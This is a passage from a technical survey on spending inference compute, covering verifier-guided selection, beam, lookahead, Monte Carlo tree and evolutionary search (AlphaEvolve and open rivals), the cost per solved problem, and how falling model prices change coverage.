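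| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| Always one judge call per attempt | 0.10 points | 2.58 points |
| Always nine judge calls per attempt | 1.69 points | 3.84 points |

Across all his tests, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one test. Some of those rules were easy to beat. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH because small budgets didn't allow even one attempt, so it submitted no answer. A rule that switched to a cheaper model when the budget was too small would probably have done much better. The verifier in that test was also simulated.

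The results for software agents on SWE-bench Verified are more useful because the best threshold changed with the number of attempts. With one attempt, a fixed threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to submit. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The best version of SPLIT lost 0.33 points on average, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates on every issue lost 2.36, and a version that chose between the two automatically lost 0.56.

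SPLIT can choose well even when its predictions are poor. On MATH, its largest error in predicted success averaged 11 points, but its choices were only 0.54 points worse than the best ones. Most of the error was the same for every option, so it didn't change their ranking. The labelled problems still have to resemble the real ones, and the developer has to measure the verifier again after changing the model.

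Under this formula, once the verifier has accepted one attempt, further attempts at that problem can't raise the chance that the submission is right, so the system can stop and use the rest of the budget on other problems. In simulations based on CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted attempt used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems, and choosing the model again after each rejection, raised success by 0.56 points on average. The gain was small partly because none of the models ever solved most of the problems.

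## Tree search and evolutionary search

When a verifier judges only finished attempts, the model completes many that went wrong early. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. A run then succeeds 1.2% of the time (0.8²⁰). If a perfect check examines every step and allows up to three tries at each, the model gets past a given step 99.2% of the time and past all 20 steps 85% of the time. A successful run takes about 25 tries in total.

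Reaching an 85% chance of success by repeating whole runs would take 165 runs, or 3,300 step attempts, even with a perfect check at the end. Restarting a run that goes wrong at step 15 discards 14 correct steps, whereas checking each step keeps them.

### When the check makes mistakes

With a weaker check, the chance of getting all 20 steps right falls:

| Check | Up to 3 tries per step | Up to 6 tries | Unlimited tries |
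|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Rejects 10% of right steps | 64% | 99% | 100% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong steps | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| Makes both mistakes | 41% | 57% | 58% |

As with whole attempts, more tries make up for right steps that the check rejects, but not for wrong steps that it accepts. If the check accepts 10% of wrong steps, an accepted step is right 97.6% of the time. The chance that 20 accepted steps are all right is then 0.976²⁰, or 61%, and for 100 steps it is 8%. The precision ceiling applies at every step, so a long task needs a much more accurate check than a short one.

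Most step verifiers score steps instead of accepting or rejecting them, and most search methods keep the highest-scoring branches. A correct step can therefore be discarded if enough wrong ones score higher.

### Three searches on one small tree

Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 5 and 12, using each once. The answer is (5 − 3) × 12. The model proposes four first steps and two ways to finish each, and a step verifier gives the first steps these invented scores:

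| First step | Numbers left | Score | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 5 = 17 | 17 and 3 | 0.7 | 20 or 14 |
| 3 × 5 = 15 | 15 and 12 | 0.6 | 27 or 3 |
| 5 − 3 = 2 | 12 and 2 | 0.5 | 24 or 14 |
| 12 − 3 = 9 | 9 and 5 | 0.2 | 14 or 4 |

Beam search works on *N* partial solutions at a time. The model writes *N* first steps, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps the best *N*/*M*. The model then writes *M* continuations of each, which brings the number back to *N*, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. With *N* = 4 and *M* = 2, the search keeps the branches that start with 17 and 15 and ends up with 20, 14, 27 and 3. It has dropped the only branch that leads to 24, and it can't go back. Independent sampling doesn't rule out a branch this way, because every new attempt can start with 5 − 3.

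Lookahead search scores a step by where it leads. The model extends each possible first step with its most likely continuation, and the verifier scores the result before the search chooses which branches to keep. If the model would multiply 12 and 2, the verifier scores a result of 24, and the search keeps the right branch. If the model would add them instead, the verifier scores a result of 14, and the search would probably still drop the branch. With lookahead, the first round takes eight steps instead of four.

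Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a branch, plays it out to the end, scores the result and adds the score to the branch's record. A common rule picks the branch with the highest value of

$$\text{average score} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{all playouts so far})}{\text{playouts of this branch}}}$$

The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and a result *x* scores 1 − |24 − *x*|/24, so results closer to 24 score higher. After one playout of each branch, the search could go like this:

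| Playout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step gives | 17 | 15 | 2 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Result | 20 | 27 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 24 |
| Score | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1 |

The branches with 15 and 17 look best at first, but their second playouts lower their averages. The search then returns to the branch with 2 and finds the answer. It never discards a branch permanently, but here it needs seven playouts on a tree with only eight endings. On a real problem, each playout can require generating most of a full solution.

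### The founding comparison

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared best-of-n, beam search and lookahead search on 500 MATH problems. A version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, and a verifier trained on automatically generated labels scored each step. All the methods chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores. Budgets were measured in full solutions and went up to 256, so looking *k* steps ahead with *N* beams counted as *N* × (*k* + 1) solutions.

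Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often did worse at large budgets. Lookahead was generally the weakest method at the same budget. Looking three steps ahead means the budget allows only a quarter as many beams, and Snell and colleagues suspect that a stronger search also exploits more of the verifier's mistakes. Some solutions that search chose ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others stopped after one or two steps.

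The best method depended on the difficulty of the problem. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. The model solved these problems fairly often, so a harder search mostly amplified the verifier's errors. Beam search was consistently better on the third and fourth levels, where correct answers are rarer and guidance along the way is more useful. No method made much progress on the hardest level.

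Choosing the best search method for each difficulty level nearly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 solutions instead of 64. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts, eight times the largest search budget in the study. They got similar results when they estimated difficulty from the verifier's scores instead of an answer key, although some of the gain disappeared at larger budgets. A practical system would need to estimate difficulty with much less compute.

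They found a similar saving with a model fine-tuned to revise its own earlier answers, where 64 attempts could beat 256 independent ones. One long chain of revisions worked best on easy problems, and several shorter chains worked best on hard ones. The verifier or a vote still had to choose among the revisions, because the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones at the next revision.

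Snell and colleagues also compared the smaller model, using extra compute, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. To match total compute, they counted pretraining as well as use. If *M* is the ratio of model sizes and *R* is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in pretraining, the smaller model can spend

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its usual compute on each answer. For *M* = 14, that is about 258 times at *R* = 0.16, but only 16 times at *R* = 22, because a heavily used model spreads its training cost over many more answers. The smaller model generally won on easy and medium problems or with light use. The larger one won on the hardest problems and often with heavy use.

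### Sharing the budget between branches

Beam search gives nothing to the branches it drops. *Inference Scaling Laws* introduces a gentler method called REBASE, which divides the next round of continuations between branches according to their scores. If the remaining budget is *B* and branch *j* scores *R*ⱼ, the number of continuations is

$$W_j = \text{Round}\left(B\,\frac{e^{R_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T}}\right)$$

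where *T* controls how strongly the method favours high scores. In the puzzle, with *B* = 4 and *T* = 0.2, the four branches get 2, 1, 1 and 0 continuations. The right branch survives in third place, with one chance to reach 24.

The paper tested REBASE with Llemma, a family of models trained for mathematics, on 500 MATH problems. A weighted vote again chose the answers.

| Model and method | Solutions | Operations (10¹⁴) | Accuracy |
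|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B, independent sampling | 256 | 10.0 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B, REBASE | 32 | 1.48 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B, independent sampling | 64 | 12.1 | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B, REBASE | 32 | 7.08 | 49.2% |

The small model with search matched the large model with sampling using about an eighth of the compute. But these figures seem to exclude the verifier, a 34-billion-parameter model that processed every solution. With REBASE, the larger model's solutions took 4.8 times as much compute as the smaller one's, which is about the ratio of the two models' sizes. Including the same verifier for both models would have made that ratio about 1.7. By the same estimate, the small model with search would have used about a third of the compute of the large model with sampling, rather than an eighth.

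REBASE did about as well as sampling on the easier MATH problems and clearly better on the harder ones, which fits the pattern Snell and colleagues found. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than sampling at every budget. Its playouts used a lot of compute, and it left many solutions unfinished, so fewer answers were available for voting.

*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer comparison. Qwen2.5-3B with eight beams and a step verifier scored 94.7% on GSM8K, 76.2% on MATH-500 and 30.4% on OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems. Qwen2.5-32B without search scored 93.9%, 80.3% and 32.7%. The small model came close, but the comparison doesn't show how much of its gain came from search, since best-of-n with the same verifier might have produced some of it. Search also adds waiting time that operation counts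 don't include, because each round has to wait for its slowest branch. In the paper's tests, the median share of time spent waiting was roughly 20% to 55%.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, choose which partial solution to continue by its best likely outcome instead of its average. Their method writes several partial solutions, completes each a few times, and uses the highest scores to predict the best score that many more completions would give. It then spends the rest of the budget on the partial solution with the highest prediction. For example, suppose completions of one partial solution have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and completions of another have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 completions scores about 0.75 on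 average for the first and 0.90 for the second.

The method got higher reward scores than best-of-n at the same budget. This is weaker evidence than higher accuracy, because widely varying scores for a partial solution could mean that the reward model scores it inaccurately.

### When wider beams don't help

In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested eight open models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Accuracy fell sharply for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B when beam search kept more than two beams, and fell less sharply for models not trained to reason at length. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, keeping more beams left accuracy flat or lowered it.

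Their beam search kept the partial texts to which the model assigned the highest probability, rather than using a verifier to choose them. A probable text isn't necessarily correct. The result is good evidence against using probability to guide a search, but weak evidence about the searches that Snell and colleagues tested.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of guidance directly. They ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One version favored steps with low perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. The other used a trained step verifier. With *k* beams, the model wrote *k* continuations of each, so the search chose from *k*² candidates. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from one beam to four.

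| Model | Guided by perplexity | Guided by step verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | within 0.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | −3.9 | +8.9 |

Dalal and colleagues blame the losses on the same effect that makes the winning score in best-of-n too high. Suppose one of *n* candidates is right, its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ, and every score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate gets a boost of roughly σ√(2 ln(*n* − 1)) from luck. This boost exceeds Δ once *n* is larger than

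$$\hat{n} = 1 + e^{\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The limit is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ and 91 when Δ is three times σ, so a somewhat better verifier can support a much wider search.

The formula explains why gains shrink, but it doesn't fully explain the losses. Suppose Δ equals σ and there are 16 candidates, far beyond the limit. The right one still has the highest score about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. Under these assumptions, choosing by score is always better than choosing at random. It can only be worse if the scores favour wrong steps, as perplexity could if wrong steps often sound more fluent or predictable.

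Dalal and colleagues also didn't find the point at which the step verifier stops helping. They tried at most four beams, because at that width one subject with one random seed took about a week on a GPU.

### What a proof that beam search helps requires

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a modified beam search can find the right answer with far fewer samples than best-of-n on long problems. In a 20-step example, it takes an average of 87 attempts to sample a correct complete solution, and this number grows exponentially with the number of steps, but it takes an average of only 1.25 attempts to sample a correct next step, however long the problem is.

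Their search ranks partial answers by probability, which it estimates by sampling, and uses a reward model only on complete answers. The guarantee requires enough samples at each step for the right continuation to appear, and a limit on the reward model's error. It also requires the right answer to lead from the start. For every length *t*, and every other possible beginning of that length,

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{P(\text{first } t \text{ tokens of the right answer})}{P(\text{other } t \text{ tokens})} \ge \kappa$$

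for some positive number κ. Without this condition, He and colleagues construct a case in which a search with one beam loses the right answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws.

The condition is so strong that a model satisfying it would find the right answer at temperature 0 without any search. For two beginnings that differ only in their last token, it requires the right token to be at least e^(κ*t*) times as likely as any alternative, so the right token is always the most likely one. The required ratio also grows with length. If κ is 0.01, the right token must be about 148 times as likely as any alternative by the 500th token. The theorem is useful for understanding search when a system can only sample from a model, but it doesn't cover the hard problems where search would be most valuable.

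The paper also shows that ordinary beam search can lose a right answer by chance. If the model has many unlikely continuations, a few will turn up in any sample and look more common than they are, which can push the right one out of the beam. When the right continuation has a 2% chance at each step, in some cases beam search with 156 samples per step still loses the right answer at least half the time. He and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding continuations that appear too rarely in the sample.

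### Evolving whole programs

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of complete solutions, changes some of the better ones, scores the results and repeats. It doesn't judge unfinished work, so if software can score each complete solution, the search needs no step verifier.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, which uses evolutionary search. The user supplies a scoring program and a complete starting program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration, and gives them and their scores to a language model, which proposes edits to the parent. The scoring program then runs the edited version, often starting with easy tests to reject bad programs with little compute. The system adds promising programs to the database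 for later rounds.

The search changed the marked code, the examples in the prompt and sometimes the instructions, while the scoring program and the weights of the two language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro, stayed fixed. The database deliberately keeps varied programs as well as the best ones, so an idea that scores badly at first has a better chance of surviving than it would in a narrow beam search.

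For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for a solution rather than evolving the solution itself. Each program had a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Ordinary software written by the language model therefore did much of the searching.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48 multiplications of individual numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

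AlphaEvolve also made an important piece of code in Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google Cloud. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system improved a program for correcting DNA sequencing errors, which cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. The system also helped raise the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

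Long searches like these need a scoring program that is hard to exploit. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a search for a better upper limit on how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program, and each version ran for about five hours on one GPU. The optimisation used rounded numbers, so the researchers then recomputed the result in exact fractions to make sure the reported limit did not depend on a rounding error.

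### Evolution against plain sampling

Good results from an evolutionary search don't show that evolution was necessary. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first sampled programs from the model independently and kept the best. The second sampled a batch, showed the model a random selection of the programs that ran, regardless of score, and then sampled another batch. AlphaEvolve is not public and its budget is unknown, so they compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, at $20 per problem.

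Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. Higher is better in all four of these examples:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
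| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Plain sampling may do so well partly because each program can run its own numerical search. The kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres can touch another of the same size, is a clear exception to the close results. AlphaEvolve was far ahead there, but its lead could come from a larger budget or more expert knowledge as well as from better search. The comparison with ShinkaEvolve is also uncertain, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of it per problem.

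*CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another open evolutionary system, which beat ShinkaEvolve and a third system, OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. This shows that the design of an evolutionary system can matter, but not that evolutionary systems are better than plain sampling.

The information people give a system can matter more than how it searches. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known circle packing in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three without them. Gideoni and colleagues tested ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods on the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better. All three methods, like AlphaEvolve, improved the previous limit from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, the three methods reached 0.3482, an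 improvement about 20 times as large.

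## What attempts cost and what falling prices buy

Coverage curves show the number of attempts but not what they cost whoever runs the model. The cost per solved problem is the total cost of computation, checking and the harm from wrong submissions across a set of problems, divided by the number of problems solved.

Suppose an attempt costs *G* to generate and *V* to check, and a wrong submission does *W* worth of harm. A system works through many similar problems and samples each one until the verifier accepts an attempt. With *p* as the chance that an attempt is correct, and *t* and *f* as the verifier's true and false positive rates,

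$$\text{cost per solved problem} = \frac{G+V}{tp} + W\,\frac{f(1-p)}{tp}$$

The first term is the cost of the 1/(*tp*) attempts it takes to get one that is both correct and accepted. The second is the harm from the wrong submissions made along the way.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 50 cents, a check costs 5 cents and a wrong submission costs $10. The model is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Each solved problem then costs $2.50 for generation, $0.25 for checking and $2 for wrong submissions. Halving the price of an attempt would save $1.25, and halving the false positive rate would save $1.

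When problems differ in difficulty, the average cost hides how expensive the later successes are. Brown and colleagues put the price of one DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct attempt at a SWE-bench Lite issue at $0.0072. Combining that price with their coverage results for the 300 issues gives:

| Attempts per issue | Total cost | Issues with a correct fix | Average cost per issue | Cost per additional issue |
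|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.16 | 15.9% | $0.05 | – |
| 5 | $10.80 | 29.6% | $0.12 | $0.21 |
| 250 | $540 | 56% | $3.21 | $6.69 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Going from 5 attempts to 250 costs about 30 times as much per additional issue solved as going from 1 to 5. If the coverage exponent β is 0.3 and an attempt costs 50 cents, the next success costs about $170 after 100 failures per problem and $1,700 after 1,000.

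### Why a hundred attempts cost less than a hundred requests

Before writing anything, a model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. Many attempts at the same prompt can share this cache, so the server needs to process the prompt only once.

Processing a shared prompt once for all attempts saves more when the prompt is long. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, cite measurements of Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip, which took about 0.23 milliseconds per prompt token and 22 milliseconds per output token. At those speeds, a 128-token question takes 0.03 seconds to read and a 300-token answer takes 6.6 seconds to write, so sharing the prompt saves almost nothing. A prompt containing 100,000 tokens of code would take 23 seconds to read, and a 2,000-token answer would take 44 seconds to write. Sharing that prompt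 among 100 attempts would cut the total time by about a third. The real speeds would differ for such a long prompt, but sharing it would still save more than sharing a short one. Agents can share less, because each run builds up its own history after the first step.

Large batches provide a separate saving. The chip loads the model's weights from memory to generate each token, and one load can serve many attempts at once. Chatbot providers often keep batches small so that replies arrive quickly, which leaves part of the chip idle. Someone who wants 100 attempts usually cares more about when the whole set finishes than about the speed of each one, so the server can use larger batches. Brown and colleagues conclude that repeated sampling can cost less than the same number of chatbot requests, but don't measure the difference.

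Customers benefit only if the provider passes the savings on, as providers commonly do for stored prompts. An OpenRouter executive says in Phillips (2026), *The AI boom has a new complication*, that tokens read from the cache are typically much cheaper than other tokens.

### Five cheap attempts or one expensive one

In 2024 Brown and colleagues compared several attempts from a cheap model with single attempts from two more expensive ones, all using the same agent software on SWE-bench Lite.

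| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues with a correct fix | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The cheap model's 29.6% is coverage, which counts an issue as solved if any of the five fixes is correct, so its apparent win on both counts leaves out selection. A user would have to pick one fix without seeing the benchmark's tests. To match Claude's single attempt, the selection method would have to find a correct fix on 90% of the issues that have one. The best method in CodeMonkeys did so on about 82%, which here would give a score of 24.3%, roughly level with GPT-4o's. Selection would also add to the cheap model's cost, which would reach GPT-4o's if selection cost 9 cents per issue.

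Brown and colleagues also compared the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, giving each the same amount of computation. The smaller model always had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

The larger model needs about nine times as much computation per token, so the smaller one gets about nine attempts for each of the larger one's. On a hard problem, the smaller model does better if its success rate is more than about a ninth of the larger model's. Its rate probably fell below that on many of the programming problems. Lucky guesses may have helped the smaller model on MATH, but they can't explain its lead on formal proofs.

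More recently, Meir and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-20b on HumanEval, with test suites as the verifier. The smallest model cost the least in dollars at every coverage level they compared. However, they gave only that model their improved method of dividing attempts among problems, so part of its advantage comes from the method. HumanEval is also easy for current models.

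Their practical advice is more useful. They suggest running the small model first and sending only the problems it fails to the large one. Llama 3.1 8B solved 64% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and Llama 3.3 70B solved 85%. If an attempt by the large model takes 8.75 times as much computation as one by the small model, trying the small model first reduces the average computation per problem from 8.75 small-model attempts to 4.2. It also solves at least as many problems, because the large model still attempts every problem the small one fails. This requires good tests, since a problem isn't sent to the large model if the small model's wrong program passes.

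*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, finds that open-source models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. A buyer who switches from a closed model to an equivalent open-source one could therefore make ten attempts for the price of one.

### More attempts or more checks

When the verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning, a check can cost more than an attempt. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared spending a fixed budget on a majority vote with spending it on fewer solutions and several written checks of each. If the model writes *S* solutions and checks each one *V* times, the cost in units of one solution is

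$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2. With 32 checks per solution, four solutions then cost 260 units, as much as a vote among 260 solutions.

When Singhi and colleagues counted the computation used by the checks, checking needed more computation than voting to reach the same accuracy. With Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, checking matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions but 8 times as much computation, and it needed 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, checking needed 4 times as much computation to match the vote and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%.

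The size of the gains is uncertain because the tests were small. A 3.8% gain on 128 MATH problems is at most about five problems. A 2.5% gain on 64 GPQA questions, which took 256 times the computation, is fewer than two questions. The finding that voting is better at small budgets is more convincing because it held across several models and subjects.

Written checks were most useful on hard problems. On AIME 2024, they nearly doubled the vote's accuracy but took 256 times as much computation. A verifier fine-tuned to check solutions needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation used by an ordinary model that was only instructed to check them.

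Singhi and colleagues estimated how best to divide computation between generating solutions and checking them, for budgets large enough to justify checking. The best number of solutions grew as *C*^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as *C*^0.39, where *C* is the compute budget. With ten times the computation, a system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each. These exponents come from one model on MATH, but in tests on other models it was also better to increase solutions faster than checks. The results don't apply to a test suite or proof checker that takes almost no computation to run.

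### Moving on from stubborn problems

A budget for many problems also has to be divided among them. Meir and colleagues compare two policies. The first keeps trying a problem until it is solved, then starts the next. The second, which they call Reset-and-Discard, tries every problem once, removes the solved ones and repeats.

The second policy is better because each failure is evidence that a problem is hard. A problem with 20 failed attempts is probably a worse use of the next attempt than a problem with one. Meir and colleagues prove that no other way of distributing the same number of independent attempts solves more problems on average, unless the system knows in advance which problems are easy. This also holds with an imperfect verifier, as long as it accepts correct attempts more often than wrong ones.

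They tested both policies on the SWE-bench Lite attempts that Brown and colleagues had recorded, using the 266 issues with consistent tests.

| Share of issues solved | Attempts, finishing each issue first | Attempts, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 |
| 15% | 9,576 | 293 |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 |

Taking turns reduced the dollar cost by a factor of 18 to 38. The savings are this large mainly because the first policy can use up the whole budget on one impossible issue, which few developers would allow.

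A more realistic alternative is to give every problem up to *k* attempts and stop at the first success. Taking turns saves nothing over this, because after *k* full rounds it has made the same number of attempts at each problem. But it lets the developer stop at any time with a good result, without choosing *k* in advance. Compared with making all *k* attempts even after a success, taking turns gives a smaller saving, of 5% to 25% in Iyengar's simulations.

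Returning to a problem later may mean processing its prompt again. Meir and colleagues estimated the effect on GSM8K, assuming that taking turns among problems never reuses a stored prompt and that finishing each problem before starting the next always does. With the same chip time, Llama 3.1 8B solved 95.6% of the problems by taking turns and 50.0% by finishing each one first.

On GSM8K, verifier errors increased the share of problems solved. The system had a budget averaging one attempt per problem and kept attempting each problem until the verifier accepted an answer. It solved 33.6% of problems with a perfect verifier and 67.5% with one that accepted a quarter of wrong answers. The faulty verifier helped by accepting wrong answers to hard problems, which left more attempts for the others. This is an improvement only if wrong submissions carry no penalty.

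The optimality result also treats all problems as equally valuable. A mathematician who wants a proof of one particular theorem gains nothing from a policy that yields proofs of easier ones instead.

### Two prices that fall at different speeds

Reports of falling AI prices often confuse the price of reaching a given level of performance, using whichever model does it most cheaply at the time, with the price of running the same model. Only a fall in the second makes further attempts from a fixed model cheaper.

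*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI report that tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 13-fold a year. The rate was 75-fold a year when a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about $0.30 per question with an OpenAI model from early 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

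That comparison involves two different models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lists several reasons why reaching a given score gets cheaper. Newer, smaller models match older, larger ones, partly by learning from their outputs, and newer models can also reason more briefly. Both changes require new weights, but better serving software and cheaper hardware can also reduce the cost of running an old model.

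Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of falling prices using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They found that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To reduce the effect of changing profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. They count better training data and smaller models trained on larger ones' outputs as better algorithms, so much of this gain is unavailable to a model with fixed weights.

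The price of an unchanged model has fallen much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of the same model from the same provider fell about 7% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). An earlier version of the paper reported declines of 10% and 52%, but those figures included a final month in which the source of the prices changed.

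All of the quality-adjusted fall in price came from better models going on sale at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

A 40% annual fall is still much smaller than a 13-fold fall, which is 92%. One reason is that Zhu measures the price per token, which misses savings from newer models that need fewer tokens. Zhu also estimates a price for the whole market, while the Epoch AI report follows the cheapest option for a particular test. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest sufficiently capable models, the price per token fell by just 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level of capability. Differences in token use may explain much of the remaining gap, but Zhu's data on the cost of whole tasks are too limited to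 show this. Cheap models may also do better on benchmarks than on other work, which would make the 13-fold figure too high for most users.

The average price US companies paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September, according to data from the spending platform Ramp cited in Roytburg (2026), *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. In October, Phillips reported that an index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54% since late May.

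These averages don't show the price of a fixed model either. They fall when customers switch to cheaper models or reuse more stored prompts, even if no posted price changes. Some of the decline did come from price cuts. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, which gives users five attempts for the former price of one. The slow average decline that Zhu found therefore doesn't rule out a sudden, large price cut for a particular model.

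Token prices fell in 2026 even though chip rents rose, as Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. Phillips attributes the fall to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who rents chips to run an open model doesn't benefit from that price war and may have paid more per attempt, unless better software made up the difference.

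Always using the newest model can also become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. A fixed budget then buys fewer attempts each year, although each attempt is more likely to succeed.

### What cheaper attempts do to coverage

If the budget stays the same and the price falls, the number of attempts rises in proportion. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's problems are still unsolved and −ln coverage falls as *k*^(−0.3). One year of each price trend would have this effect:

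| Price trend | Attempts for the same money | Problems still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, 7% fall | 1.07 times as many | 9.8% |
| Quality-adjusted price, 40% fall | 1.7 times as many | 8.6% |
| Cheapest route to a given score, 13-fold fall | 13 times as many | 4.8% |

The 13-fold fall reduces failures by a factor of about 2.1, while the 7% fall reduces them by about 2%. At 7% a year, the same model's price would take around 37 years to fall 13-fold. The 80% cut to GPT-5.6 Luna's price would reduce failures by about 37% at once.

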